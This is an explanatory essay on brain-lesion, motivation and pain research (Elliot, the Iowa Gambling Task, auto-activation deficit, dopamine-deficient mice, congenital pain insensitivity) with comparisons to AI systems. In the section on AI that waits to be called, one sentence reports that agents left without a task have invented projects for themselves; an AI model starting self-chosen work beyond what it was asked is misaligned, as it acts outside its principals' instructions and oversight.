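Only one of these social tests required Elliot to choose anything. After producing plenty of workable plans in one session, he smiled and said, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!" At work, he might spend a whole afternoon considering whether to sort documents by date, size or relevance, or spend all day reading one of them and forget about the sorting.

Eslinger and Damasio reported in 1985 that Elliot took about two hours to get ready, and that shaving and washing his hair could take an entire day. Choosing a restaurant might also take hours. He discussed the seating, menu and management of each one, drove round to see how busy they were, and still couldn't decide. A popular story that he spent hours every morning choosing his socks is close to this report, but Damasio's account of his mornings doesn't mention socks. It says only that he needed prompting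 to get started and prepare for work.

*Descartes' Error* does not name the patient in another story often told about Elliot. Damasio offered this man two dates for his next appointment, a few days apart. The man spent almost half an hour listing reasons for and against each, including other engagements and the likely weather. When the researchers told him to come on the second date, he said "That's fine" and left.

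Damasio took some time to notice that Elliot's emotions had changed. Elliot was pleasant and controlled, which didn't suggest a problem, but he described his own ruin with detachment. After looking at pictures of burning houses and drowning people, he said that subjects that once stirred strong emotions in him no longer caused any reaction, good or bad.

Elliot's case can't establish that he couldn't decide because he couldn't feel, since the same operation impaired both. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) describes mixed results from studies of larger groups. Patients with this kind of damage often have blunted emotions, as Elliot did, and their skin reacts less to disturbing pictures. But the damage doesn't seem to blunt everyone's emotions. One group of patients responded normally when experimenters tried to put them in different moods,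 and they were generally more prone to negative feelings than healthy people.

### Somatic markers

Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means bodily). It has four steps:

1. Something turns out well or badly, and the body reacts, for example with a racing heart or a tight stomach.
2. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex stores a link between that kind of situation and that bodily state.
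3. When a similar option comes to mind later, the brain recreates the bodily state, or simulates it without involving the body. The person may or may not notice.
4. The recreated state marks the option as good or bad. Bad options drop out early, and the promising ones get more attention and stay in mind for longer.

Damasio argues that ranking options requires a criterion, and that markers supply it. A person still has to use logic to compare the remaining options. Markers also signal when to stop comparing. Most people would find comparing appointment dates tedious and slightly embarrassing after a minute or two, and would pick one.

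Damasio's group tested the idea with a card game, the Iowa Gambling Task. A player receives $2,000 in play money and draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card pays something, but some also carry a fine. Nobody tells the player how the decks differ.

| Decks | Pay per card | Pay for ten cards | Fines in ten cards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (bad) | $100 | $1,000 | $1,250 | −$250 |
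| C and D (good) | $50 | $500 | $250 | +$250 |

A player would lose $2,500 over the game by drawing only from the bad decks, and win $2,500 by drawing only from the good ones. The fines are irregular, and most people can't keep an exact running total for four decks.

Healthy players start out liking the bad decks and gradually move to the good ones. Antoine Bechara and colleagues reported in 1997 that these players also began to sweat slightly before drawing from a bad deck, which the researchers measured by how well the skin conducted electricity. Both the sweating and the shift towards the good decks began before the players could explain what was wrong with the bad ones. Patients with ventromedial damage kept drawing from the bad decks and never began sweating in advance. Some of them worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them.

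The result seemed to show that bodily signals guided players' choices before they consciously knew which decks were better. Tiago Maia and James McClelland disputed this in 2004. Bechara's team had asked players open questions about what they thought was going on, and people often know more than they volunteer. When Maia and McClelland repeated the game with more detailed questions, they found that players knew which decks were better much earlier than the 1997 experiment had suggested. If players already knew, their choices can be explained without an unconscious bodily signal.

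In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied that Maia and McClelland had tested no patients and measured no skin responses. They also argued that a marker can be conscious, and that it is whatever comes between knowing which choice is better and making it. Maia and McClelland's players knew the better strategy more reliably than they followed it.

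This reply is reasonable, but it means dropping the most striking part of the original finding. A later experiment measured both knowledge and skin responses. Most players knew enough to choose well after about 40 cards, and before that point no warning signal distinguished the bad decks from the good ones. Players who later showed such knowledge reacted more strongly *after* a fine from a bad deck. This better fits the idea that the body helps people learn from losses than the idea that it warns them in advance.

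The skin responses may also reflect how much is at stake rather than whether the choice is a bad one. In the original game, the bad decks had both the largest fines and the largest payments. Tomb and colleagues rearranged the game so that the good decks had the largest sums, and players then sweated more before choosing from those decks. Stocco and Fum (2007) list this experiment among the early challenges to the hypothesis.

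Barnaby Dunn and colleagues reviewed these problems in 2006. They added that there was little causal evidence that bodily signals improve anyone's play, and that simpler explanations could account for the results. Damasio can reply that the brain can simulate a marker without involving the body. But that makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a normal decision without any bodily reaction no longer counts against it.

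One of the simpler explanations for the patients' poor play is the order of the cards. The bad decks look attractive at first because the heavy fines come later, so a player has to form a preference and then reverse it. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards in 2005 so that the fines appeared early, patients with ventromedial damage played about as well as healthy people. They seem to have less trouble sensing danger than changing their minds about something that used to be good.

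Schneider and Koenigs describe patients who prefer one item to a second, and the second to a third, but then choose the third over the first. In another experiment, patients kept choosing a food after eating their fill of it, which looks more like habit than goal-directed behaviour. These patients also discount delayed rewards more steeply than other people. All of these are failures to work out how much something is worth and to keep that estimate up to date.

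The critics have seriously weakened the claim that decisions depend on signals from the body, but not so much the broader claim that decisions depend on some form of evaluation. Elliot knew the facts and could reason logically, yet he couldn't run his life. He seems to have lost something like a working value function, whether or not it relied on signals from his body.

### When losing emotion pays

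The same losses can be an advantage. Baba Shiv and colleagues showed this in 2005 with an investment game. Each player had $20 and played 20 rounds. In each round the player could keep a dollar or bet it on a coin toss. The bettor lost the dollar on heads and received $2.50 on tails, so a bet was worth

$$0.5 \times \$0 + 0.5 \times \$2.50 = \$1.25$$

on average, compared with $1 for not betting. The best policy is to bet every time. It yields $25 on average and leaves the player with less than the original $20 only about 13% of the time.

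Shiv's team compared fifteen patients with damage to areas involved in emotion (the amygdala, the orbitofrontal cortex or the insula and nearby cortex), seven patients with damage elsewhere, and nineteen healthy people. The last column of this table shows what a player would end up with, on average, by betting as often as each group did.

| Group | Rounds in which they bet | Average final amount | Expected at that rate |
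|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to emotion areas | 84% | $25.70 | $24.19 |
| Healthy people | 58% | $22.80 | $22.88 |
| Damage elsewhere | 61% | $20.07 | $23.04 |

Part of the gap in earnings was luck. The patients with damage to emotion areas won more tosses than expected by chance, and those with damage elsewhere won fewer. The betting rates are better evidence. Healthy people became cautious over the course of the game, especially after losing a toss, when they bet only about 41% of the time. The patients with damage to emotion areas bet 85% of the time after a loss. They were right to ignore the previous result, because one coin toss doesn't affect the next.

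Benedetto De Martino, Colin Camerer and Ralph Adolphs looked for the source of this caution in 2010. They tested S.M. and another patient without a working amygdala for *loss aversion*, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. Economists often describe it with a number, λ (lambda). Someone with a given λ accepts an even chance of winning an amount $G$ or losing an amount $L$ if

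$$0.5 \times G - 0.5 \times \lambda \times L > 0$$

Suppose a gamble offers an even chance of winning $30 or losing $20. A person with λ = 2, a fairly typical value, weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, so they value the gamble at 15 − 20 = −5 and refuse it. A person with λ = 1 weighs losses and gains equally, values the gamble at 15 − 10 = 5, and accepts it. The gamble gains $5 on average, so refusing it repeatedly would be expensive.

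Both patients were much less loss-averse than healthy people of similar age and background. They still responded normally when the average value or the riskiness of a gamble changed, so they still cared about money and could calculate. Two patients are limited evidence, but the result is consistent with S.M.'s behaviour around snakes.

Damage to brain areas tied to emotion may also offer some protection outside the laboratory. Vietnam veterans with wounds in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex had lower rates of depression than other veterans with head wounds. The patient who couldn't choose between two appointment dates had driven calmly to the laboratory on icy roads the day before, while other drivers panicked, braked and skidded.

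This doesn't show that people invest better without emotions. The instructions for Shiv's game gave the odds, which always favoured betting, so players had nothing to learn from a loss. In the Iowa game, a heavy fine is the only clue that a deck is bad. Someone unaffected by losses will do well in Shiv's game but badly in the Iowa game, which is closer to Elliot's business ventures.

### What the patients can tell us about machines

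The patients are weak evidence about a mind that *never* had emotions. Elliot had 35 years of ordinary emotional life before his operation, and Roger had 28. By then they had learned which people to trust, which subjects were worth studying and what other people find embarrassing. Elliot's good answers about the broken flowerpot may have drawn on memories of real quarrels. Roger's insulin routine dates from his teens, when he presumably cared whether he fell ill.

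A few cases of damage early in life provide a better test. Two people with severe frontal damage from when they were very young grew up to have major behavioural problems, although they had a lifetime to compensate. This suggests that the frontal lobes help people acquire good judgement as well as use it. But early frontal damage can disrupt much besides emotion. S.M. probably lost her amygdala as a child and reached a normal IQ, so intelligence can develop without most kinds of fear. However, she still had all her other emotions to help her learn.

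None of these people lost emotion alone. Roger lost his memory too, and Elliot lost white matter that connects large parts of the frontal lobe. Brains also adapt after an injury. Nobody tested Roger in the first weeks after his illness, so some abilities that look untouched may have disappeared and come back.

An engineer can add parts as well as remove them. The man with the appointment book needed a way to recognize when the choice no longer deserved his time, and a simple rule, such as tossing a coin after two minutes, would have been enough. The tool AI design limits the time spent on each question for much the same reason. Elliot's larger mistakes would be harder to prevent this way. To turn down the disreputable business partner, he would have had to give his friends' warnings more weight than the hope of profit, and a time limit could not have made him do that.

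Elliot did very well on IQ tests, where an examiner chose the problems, explained what counted as a good answer and told him when to stop. He failed in an office, where he had to decide for himself what to do next and when he had done enough. His scores are a reason to think that a machine without emotions could answer well-defined questions, but given his failure at work, we shouldn't assume that it could also run a company.

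## What can people and animals still do after losing motivation?

Elliot made terrible decisions, but he still acted. People with damage to the basal ganglia, movement-related structures deep in the brain, sometimes stop doing things on their own initiative. The neurologist Dominique Laplane described the first such patient in 1981, and Laplane and colleagues reported on three patients in *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (1984). Toxic substances had damaged the three patients' basal ganglia on both sides of the brain, mainly in a part called the globus pallidus. They had little or no trouble moving, and their intellectual abilities were normal. But when left alone, they did nothing for hours, and they said their minds were empty. When someone prompted them, they behaved almost normally.

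This condition has several names, including *auto-activation deficit*. *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (Habib, 2004) reports that Laplane's first patient developed it after a wasp sting.

### Mr. M at the bottom of the pool

Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* describes how Mr. M dived into his pool, took a couple of powerful strokes and stopped. He breathed out, sank to the bottom and stared ahead. He realised he was drowning and knew that a few kicks would take him to the surface, but he didn't kick. His daughter saw him from the house and dived in, and he pushed himself up just as she reached him. He told his family that he just hadn't wanted to swim anymore.

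Over the next few weeks he stopped doing almost everything else. He spent whole days in bed without getting bored, and his family had to tell him to wash, dress and come to dinner. His wife said he would have starved without her. Doctors found two large tumours in his brain, and the larger one was pressing on his basal ganglia.

Mr. M's world model still worked while he was in the pool. He knew where he was, what would happen if he stayed there and how to prevent it, and he had the strength to swim. He lacked whatever turns that kind of knowledge into effort. We have only his later account of what he was thinking, retold in a popular magazine, but neurologists have seen the same thing in other people. Habib describes a young woman whose parents left her under an umbrella on a beach and came back hours later to find her severely sunburned. She had stayed in the same place after the shade moved,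 even though, according to Scientific American, she had felt the heat.

Another of Habib's patients was a 60-year-old professor who used to start work at three in the morning. Small strokes had damaged the caudate nucleus, another part of the basal ganglia, on both sides of his brain. He could still do some of his teaching by routine, and he went to board meetings, where he never spoke first. In the neurologist's office he sat silent and motionless until someone asked him a question, which he usually answered briefly and sensibly. Whenever the neurologist asked what he had been thinking about during the silence, he said he had been thinking of nothing.

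A report like that is hard to check, since someone who had thoughts but no inclination to share them might say the same. The emptiness also isn't always complete. One of Laplane's patients felt an absolute need to count until he reached a multiple of nine, and another man lay in bed counting the ceiling tiles. Depression doesn't seem to explain these cases, because the patients don't report sadness, and depressed people tend to brood, which is almost the opposite of thinking about nothing.

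### How much of the intellect survives

People with auto-activation deficit can pass intelligence and memory tests if the examiner keeps urging them on. The professor's memory and concentration were normal, and his general intelligence was high. But he failed the card-sorting test that Elliot had passed easily, and after 50 attempts he still hadn't found the first rule. The test may have been harder for him than answering questions because the player has to think of possible rules himself.

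Planning problems are common in these patients but not universal. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) describes them as frequent, without giving a rate, and cites one patient who had lost his drive but could still plan. Estimates of how often damage to the basal ganglia causes a loss of initiative vary a lot. *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia in man* (Bhatia and Marsden, 1994) reports it in 28% of people with damage to the caudate nucleus. Habib cites a later series in which 15 of 25 people with strokes there had it.

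People can regain motivation while still planning poorly, which suggests that poor planning isn't what made them inactive. Riveros and colleagues followed LD, a 26-year-old kitchen worker whose circulation had collapsed after a heroin overdose. When he came out of a 15-day coma, he spoke and acted only when prompted. Three years later he was choosing films to watch, shopping regularly and dreaming again. His scores for loss of drive and for emotional indifference had improved by about 75%. But he still depended on other people to plan anything complicated, and he found only three of the rules in a card-sorting test, compared with about five for healthy people.

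A travelling salesman in Habib's review showed the opposite pattern. Two small strokes in the thalamus, which relays signals between the basal ganglia and the cortex, had left him inert and impaired his memory and abstract reasoning. Over the next year his memory and reasoning recovered, but his initiative didn't. LD's brain injury was widespread, so we shouldn't use his case to identify a particular circuit. Still, the two cases suggest that getting started and planning depend on partly different brain mechanisms.

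LD was also unusually lucky. Riveros and colleagues cite long-term studies in which patients' ability to start things on their own did not improve significantly, and some patients got worse. The professor had not changed after more than seven years. In that time he never complained, never seemed bored and never started a conversation with his neurologist.

### Squeezing for money

The patients might be this inactive because they have trouble controlling their muscles, because rewards no longer affect them at all, or because rewards still affect them but don't change what they do. Schmidt and colleagues tested these possibilities in *Disconnecting force from money* (2008).

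They studied thirteen people with auto-activation deficit, all of whom had damage on both sides of the brain to the globus pallidus and the striatum (the caudate nucleus, putamen and nucleus accumbens). The comparison group was thirteen people with Parkinson's disease who were off their medication. Parkinson's deprives the striatum of dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal to one another, and it often makes people apathetic too. Because both groups had disease of the basal ganglia, that alone would be unlikely to explain a difference between them.

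1. **Following instructions.** The researchers told each person how hard to squeeze a hand grip. Both groups adjusted their force to the instructions equally well, so the patients with auto-activation deficit could control their grip.
2. **Reacting to money.** Next, people could win different sums of money depending on how hard they squeezed. The researchers measured skin conductance, as in the Iowa Gambling Task, and both groups responded to the sums in much the same way.
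3. **Working for money.** The people with Parkinson's squeezed harder when there was more to win. Those with auto-activation deficit did not adjust their force to the sum.

So the patients could squeeze hard, and their bodies responded to the money, but the money didn't change how hard they squeezed. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that the damage had disconnected movement from the evaluation of rewards.

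A skin response shows that someone registered a sum of money, but not necessarily that they wanted it. With only thirteen people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest difference in those responses. But weakness in the hands can't explain why people acted on an instruction but not for a larger prize.

In an earlier experiment, *How the brain translates money into force* (2007), Pessiglione and colleagues reported that people squeeze harder for larger sums even when they can't say how much is at stake. This suggests that something other than knowing about a prize connects it to effort, which fits the case of Mr. M, who did nothing even though he knew that his life was at stake.

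The same fault might explain the empty minds. *Both mental and physical effort rise from deep sub-cortical structures* (Bownds, 2012) summarises a study that found one motivational system in the basal ganglia supporting both physical effort and mental effort, such as paying attention. Habib compares the circuits between the frontal lobes and the basal ganglia to three connected gears, one for movement, one for thought and one for emotional value. When the value gear stops, the other two stop as well, though neither is broken and a question from another person can still start them.

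Habib calls this model speculative. Laplane thought the basal ganglia switch on the frontal cortex whatever the task. The grip experiment fits Habib's model slightly better, because the patients responded to instructions normally and failed only when their effort had to depend on the value of a reward.

### Mice that starve beside their food

Researchers can come close to switching motivation off and on again in mice, which they can't do in patients. In 1995 Qun-Yong Zhou and Richard Palmiter created mice that cannot make dopamine. *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning* (Robinson, Rainwater and colleagues, 2006) explains that these mice starve to death even with unlimited tasty food. An injection of L-dopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, gets them moving and eating for only a few hours, so they need one every day.

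Mice without dopamine still prefer sugar and can still learn where food is, according to Palmiter's 2008 review, *Dopamine signaling in the dorsal striatum is essential for motivated behaviors*.

Mice without dopamine hardly move, so it is difficult to test what they have learned. To get around this, Robinson, Sandstrom and colleagues (2005), in *Distinguishing Whether Dopamine Regulates Liking, Wanting, and/or Learning About Rewards*, gave them caffeine, which makes them active without supplying dopamine. They then put the mice in a T-shaped maze with food in one arm. The caffeinated mice chose an arm at random. When they chose the one with food, they ate all of it, but they approached it about three times as slowly as mice given L-dopa. After days of this, they seemed to have learned nothing.

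When the researchers then gave the mice L-dopa, they preferred the arm with the food on the first day. They must have learned its location earlier, when they had no dopamine, but the knowledge had not affected their choices. If the researchers had stopped after the caffeine stage, they would have concluded that the mice had failed to learn, when in fact the mice lacked motivation.

Other kinds of learning do suffer. In their 2006 experiment, Robinson and colleagues gave mice a choice of two levers, only one of which delivered food. The mice had already practised pressing levers while on L-dopa. Five of them then spent twelve days on caffeine without coming to prefer the working lever. When these mice later received L-dopa, they learned the difference gradually over several days, unlike the mice in the maze. They still learned somewhat faster than beginners, so they may have learned something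 while on caffeine.

The researchers noticed a possible reason. Mice on L-dopa pressed the lever and went to the food tray within about five seconds. Mice on caffeine pressed it, wandered around the box and found the pellet later, perhaps too late to connect it with the lever. The caffeine may also have interfered with learning.

Hawkins holds that the neocortex learns through movement. A mouse without dopamine can learn where food is if something else gets it moving, but it has more trouble learning what its own actions lead to, because it doesn't follow them up. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to build a world model first and add motivation later.

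Robinson and colleagues also used a virus to restore dopamine only to the upper part of the striatum. These mice learned the lever task normally and worked as hard as ordinary mice, even when six pellets required 300 presses. This is hard to reconcile with LD's case, since Riveros and colleagues attribute his recovery to the survival of the lower part of his striatum. Researchers agree that the basal ganglia matter for motivation, but not on which parts matter most. LD's doctors tried to raise his dopamine with L-dopa for a time but saw no change, perhaps because his injury had destroyed some of the tissue that dopamine acts on.

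### Wanting, liking and learning

Berridge's comment on the maze experiment, *Espresso reward learning, hold the dopamine* (2005), accepts that the mice could like and learn about rewards without dopamine, and that what they lacked was "wanting". Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009), in *Dissecting components of reward*, define the three components as follows:

- **Liking** is the pleasure reaction to a reward, whether or not the animal is conscious of it.
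- **Wanting** is the pull that a reward, or a sign of one, exerts on behaviour. It makes an animal approach the reward and work for it.
- **Learning** is picking up what predicts what, such as which arm of a maze has food in it.

Until the late 1980s, Berridge believed, like most of the field, that dopamine produced pleasure and that liking and wanting went together. Rats' facial reactions to taste changed his mind. Rats, apes and human babies lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, so researchers can measure an animal's reaction to food without needing the animal to go and get it. Blocking dopamine makes animals want rewards less, but it doesn't change these reactions. Mice with unusually high dopamine levels head for a sweet reward more directly than normal mice do, but their facial reactions don't show more enjoyment.

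Liking depends on other chemicals and on small areas of the brain. Berridge and colleagues describe a spot of about a cubic millimetre in a rat's nucleus accumbens where an opioid drug doubles or triples the number of pleasure reactions to sugar. Almost anywhere else in the nucleus accumbens, the same drug makes the rat eat more without making it like the food more.

Animals can also learn that a cue predicts food without wanting the cue itself. In one experiment, a lever slid out of the wall just before food arrived. Some rats ran to the lever and nibbled it, while others ran to the food tray. Both groups had learned that the lever signaled food, but only the first group found the lever itself attractive.

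In another experiment, rats learned that a signal meant an intensely salty taste was coming. Rats normally dislike both the taste and the signal. When the researchers made them short of salt, the signal became attractive immediately, before the rats had tasted salt again. A value function that only stored the results of earlier tastings would still have given the signal a negative value, so the rats' brains must have combined what they had already learned about the signal with their bodies' current need for salt.

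Berridge's "wanting" is narrower than the everyday word. It doesn't require an explicit goal, and it can even work against one. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* uses addiction to argue against the older view that dopamine produces pleasure. Addictive drugs make the dopamine system more sensitive. If the older view were right, addicts should enjoy their drugs more over time and be content with less, which doesn't seem to happen in addiction.

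The mice fit Berridge's scheme well, but the human patients fit it less well because some of them seem to like things less as well as want them less. Habib describes a retired police officer who never asked for food, even after more than 24 hours without it. When it arrived, he seemed as satisfied with dishes he used to dislike as with his old favourites. A 70-year-old teacher told doctors that her nephew's death was "quite tragic", but that it was no longer such a big deal to her. Habib allows, however, that patients may still have emotions that they don't express.

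Ordinary, deliberate wanting can also fail. Mr. M had a very strong reason to swim, but it didn't motivate him. The professor had lost his appetite and enthusiasm, but he still made himself get up and eat. He said he did things "just because I ought to", so a sense of duty can apparently keep a person active, though much less than before, after most other sources of motivation are gone.

### An AI system that waits to be called

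People with auto-activation deficit rarely start things, and they tend to stop when nobody is encouraging them. The salesman dropped each activity as soon as the hospital staff left him alone. Without encouragement, these patients' thinking also seems to gradually stop. But they can still answer a question, work through a test and recognise a death in the family as a tragedy.

A chatbot that runs only when someone sends it a message is rather similar to these patients. It does nothing between messages and doesn't get bored, but its answers may be excellent. The patients make it easier to believe that such a system could be highly capable. The professor answered questions well but otherwise sat in silence, and nobody who saw only one of these behaviors would have guessed the other.

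The comparison is limited because the professor was awake the whole time and would hear the next question when it came, whereas a chatbot processes nothing between messages. Calling the chatbot's mind empty would be misleading, since that suggests it is awake but has no thoughts.

It's also much easier to keep a machine going than a patient like Mr. M. A short program can call a language model again after every step, so one instruction is enough for hours of work, and a timer can make the first call. Mr. M's family prompted him at every meal and every shower. Habib adds that with some patients, even prompting doesn't always work.

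A timer still has to send some message, and the patients and the machines respond differently to open-ended ones. The professor could answer a specific question, but when the neurologist asked whether there was anything he wanted to say, he had nothing. A language model will usually produce something in reply to such an open question, and agents left without a task have invented projects for themselves. The chatbot's inactivity comes from how its designers run it, so we can infer little from it about what the model would do if it kept running.

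The patients lost their motivation only after it had helped them learn. Even the mice without dopamine grew up on daily doses of L-dopa. The professor could still teach after his strokes, but he had built up his knowledge during a career when he was at work by three in the morning.

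## Does an intelligent system need pain?

Mr. M and the professor lost their motivation as adults, but a few people have never felt pain. Many of them grow up with normal intelligence, and nearly all injure themselves badly.

When Ana's noodles arrive, she picks up the bowl and burns herself. Nerve endings in her fingers respond to the heat. Detecting damage, or something about to cause it, is called *nociception*. She can tell that the heat is in her right thumb and how strong it is. It feels horrible, and she puts the bowl down. Detecting, locating, disliking and acting usually happen so close together that we call them all "pain", but illness and injury can separate them.

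### People born without pain

In *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain*, Cox, Reimann and colleagues (2006) traced one form of the condition to a single gene. Their search began with a ten-year-old boy who put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals for street audiences. He died at about fourteen after jumping off a roof, before they could examine him. They later found six children with the same condition in three families from northern Pakistan.

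The six children, aged 4 to 14, had never felt pain. They could feel touch, pressure and tickling, and could tell hot food from cold. When a doctor squeezed their Achilles tendons, they felt the squeeze but didn't find it unpleasant. The older ones had worked out what ought to hurt, and pretended to be in pain after football tackles.

In their first four years, all six had injured their lips or tongue by biting them, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. Most had had fractures or bone infections that were found only because they limped or stopped using a limb. Their parents, teachers and doctors considered their intelligence normal, but Cox and colleagues give no test scores.

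The gene, SCN9A, codes for a channel that lets sodium into nerve cells. Damage-sensing nerves seem to need this channel to fire. When the researchers put the children's versions of the gene into laboratory cells, the cells carried no more current than cells without the gene. So the children's damage-sensing nerves probably don't fire, and no signal of the injury reaches the brain.

Later cases are consistent with this. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* (2010) describes three girls from a Bedouin family who had lost toes and the tips of their tongues but had normal intelligence. However, most people with another form of the condition, caused by mutations in the gene NTRK1, have an intellectual disability, according to GeneReviews' *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview*. Lack of pain is unlikely to be the reason, since people with SCN9A mutations feel no pain either. NTRK1 also affects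 how nerve cells develop, and people with NTRK1 mutations can't sweat, which exposes them to dangerous fevers.

Both forms cause serious physical harm. GeneReviews describes severe joint damage as almost universal in older people with the condition. *Congenital Pain-Insensitivity Syndromes in Perioperative Anesthesia and Analgesic Target Identification* (Mckenzie, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites a group of 35 patients with the NTRK1 form who needed 358 operations and other procedures between 1990 and 2013, or about ten each. The evidence on early death is less consistent. MedlinePlus' *Congenital insensitivity to pain* states that repeated injuries often shorten people's lives. Cox and colleagues found no reported increase in early deaths in their three families, but they studied six living children, who provide limited evidence about life expectancy.

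These people lack the nerve signals that normally make an injury hurt, but they can still suffer. *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity* describes five people with a third genetic form, all of normal intellect, who felt the full range of emotions, including painful ones. In a 2014 *Case Report*, a woman with the SCN9A form developed symptoms after childbirth that resembled the pain of nerve damage, and she readily called them pain. Her brain could apparently produce the experience even though her nerves had never signalled an ordinary injury.

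### Jo Cameron's painless operations

At 66, Jo Cameron had an operation at a hospital in Inverness to remove an arthritic bone at the base of her thumb. Most patients need strong painkillers afterwards, but she took only paracetamol and rated her pain at 0 out of 10. A year earlier she had needed a new hip, and the badly worn joint had never hurt. Scotch bonnet chillies gave her a "pleasant glow", and she often noticed a burn only when she smelled her flesh burning. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide* (Habib, Okorokov et al., 2019) reports her case without naming her.

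Cameron had inherited two genetic changes. One is a rare deletion in FAAH-OUT, the researchers' name for a stretch of DNA next to the FAAH gene. The other is a common variant that weakens the FAAH enzyme, which breaks down several fatty molecules. One of these is anandamide, which acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Her blood contained about 70% more anandamide than the average for four other people, and roughly three times as much of two related molecules.

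Her condition affects more than pain. She got the lowest possible scores on questionnaires about anxiety and depression, and she said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. She also forgot words in the middle of sentences and mislaid her keys. We can't tell from one person how much the mutation contributes to each symptom, although mice with weakened FAAH also show less anxiety and some problems with short-term memory.

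Cameron was married, had brought up two children and had reached her mid-sixties before anyone investigated her condition. She fared better than the SCN9A families might lead us to expect. She may have kept more warning signals than they did, since tests found that her hands and feet had some sensitivity to harmful heat, though less than normal. Her wounds also healed unusually quickly.

### Pain that doesn't bother the person

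In 1928 Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a woman who hardly reacted when they pricked her, pinched her or struck her with hard objects. She could tell sharp from blunt, but she never tried to get away. She had *pain asymbolia*, a condition in which people recognise pain but don't mind it. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* (2021) puts the number of reported cases at about 30.

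*Asymbolia for pain* (Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda, 1988) describes six more people, who developed pain asymbolia after damage to one side of the brain. The damage always included the insula, most of which Roger also lost. Berthier and colleagues suggested that the damage had cut the connection between the areas that sense pain and the limbic system. The patients didn't withdraw from painful stimuli and seemed unable to learn to protect themselves.

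The six patients with asymbolia also failed to react to threatening gestures, and five ignored spoken threats. A fault limited to pain wouldn't explain that, because threats don't cause physical pain. In *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation*, Gerrans (2024) discusses a rival theory by the philosopher Colin Klein, in which asymbolia resembles depersonalisation, a state of detachment from oneself. One person with depersonalisation said that pain in a part of the body felt as if it were somebody else's. Gerrans combines the two ideas. He thinks the brain normally treats damage as something happening to *me*, and that people with asymbolia lose this early in processing, before distress would arise.

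Pulling away from a painful stimulus doesn't require distress. Surgeons once treated severe chronic pain with lobotomy, which cuts connections to the front of the brain. Gerrans notes that these patients felt pain as intense as before but were no longer troubled by it, and that their automatic reactions to painful stimuli were intact and often exaggerated.

The reverse of asymbolia also occurs. *Pain affect without pain sensation in a patient with a postcentral lesion* (1999) describes a 57-year-old man who, after a stroke, could find a stimulus unpleasant though he could no longer sense it as a pain in a particular place. In *Pain behavior without pain sensation* (2020), Hagiwara, Garcia-Larrea and colleagues studied four people with epilepsy who acted as if in pain during seizures but reported feeling none.

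### Roger's hand in ice water

*Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) describes a patient called Roger. Scans showed that he had lost 90% of his insula, 99% of his anterior cingulate cortex and all of his amygdala. These parts of the limbic system often become active when people are in pain, and many researchers took them to be the source of its unpleasantness. If they were right, Roger should have been the person least able to suffer. Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues tested this by putting his hand in ice water.

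The researchers put his hand in a tank of water on four days, twice with each hand, and asked him to keep it there for as long as he could. A curtain hid the tank, and nobody told him whether the water would be cold or warm. He rated the pain's intensity on two of the days and its unpleasantness on the other two. The researchers explained the difference by comparing pain to a radio, which can be loud without being annoying. They repeated the instructions every 30 seconds because of his amnesia.

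Roger took his hand out of the cold water after 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for a group of 29 healthy men. His ratings reached the maximum on three of the four days and 8.7 out of 10 on the other. He shouted, his heart rate rose, and on the third day he yelled that he wanted his hand out. In warm water he sat through the full three minutes and made jokes. A specialist who coded his facial expressions without knowing which water his hand was in found signs of pain only in the cold trials.

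Removing most of the limbic system doesn't remove pain. It may make pain worse, if the missing areas normally help to restrain it. Surgeons have also cut into the anterior cingulate to relieve chronic pain, and Feinstein and colleagues point out that the only two studies to measure such patients' responses to painful heat or cold found that their pain ratings rose. Roger's loud reactions are weaker evidence, because he is uninhibited in general and the men in the comparison group were on average 26 years younger than he was.

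Roger's case is hard to reconcile with the theory that insula damage causes asymbolia. But the damage in the asymbolia patients often spread into neighbouring areas, and doctors tested them soon after their strokes, whereas Roger's brain had 27 years to reorganise. Feinstein and colleagues reply that if his brain could recover the experience of pain without the damaged areas, those areas can't be necessary for it. That is right, but they could still contribute to pain in a healthy brain.

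Nobody knows which part of Roger's brain produces his suffering, because he moved too much in the scanner. His brainstem and thalamus, through which nearly all pain signals pass, are largely intact. Hawkins counts both as part of the "old brain", so the study doesn't refute his claim that an artificial neocortex alone would feel no pain. But it does show that a copy of the human brain could still feel pain without the structures usually listed as part of the limbic system.

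### Learning from damage

Roger explained well what unpleasantness is for. When an interviewer asked how being painful differed from being bothersome, he said that being bothersome "might be enough to teach you not to do it again".

Seymour (2019) similarly argues in *Pain* that pain's main function is to steer behaviour away from harm, both now and later. Researchers have traditionally treated pain as a sense, and a rather unreliable one, because the same injury can hurt more or less depending on what a person expects or wants. In Seymour's theory, pain works like a punishment in reinforcement learning. The *prediction error*, the difference between what happened and what the learner expected, drives the learning.

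Suppose Ana expects a score of 0 from grabbing the bowl and gets −8, an error of −8. If she corrects her expectation by half of each error, she will expect −4 next time. A second burn produces an error of only −4 and lowers her expectation to −6. She can also learn to avoid whatever comes before a burn, such as steam rising from the bowl, without getting hurt at all. A child who feels no pain gets no such score. Adults can tell the child that stoves are dangerous, but the child has to remember the warning and act on it every time.

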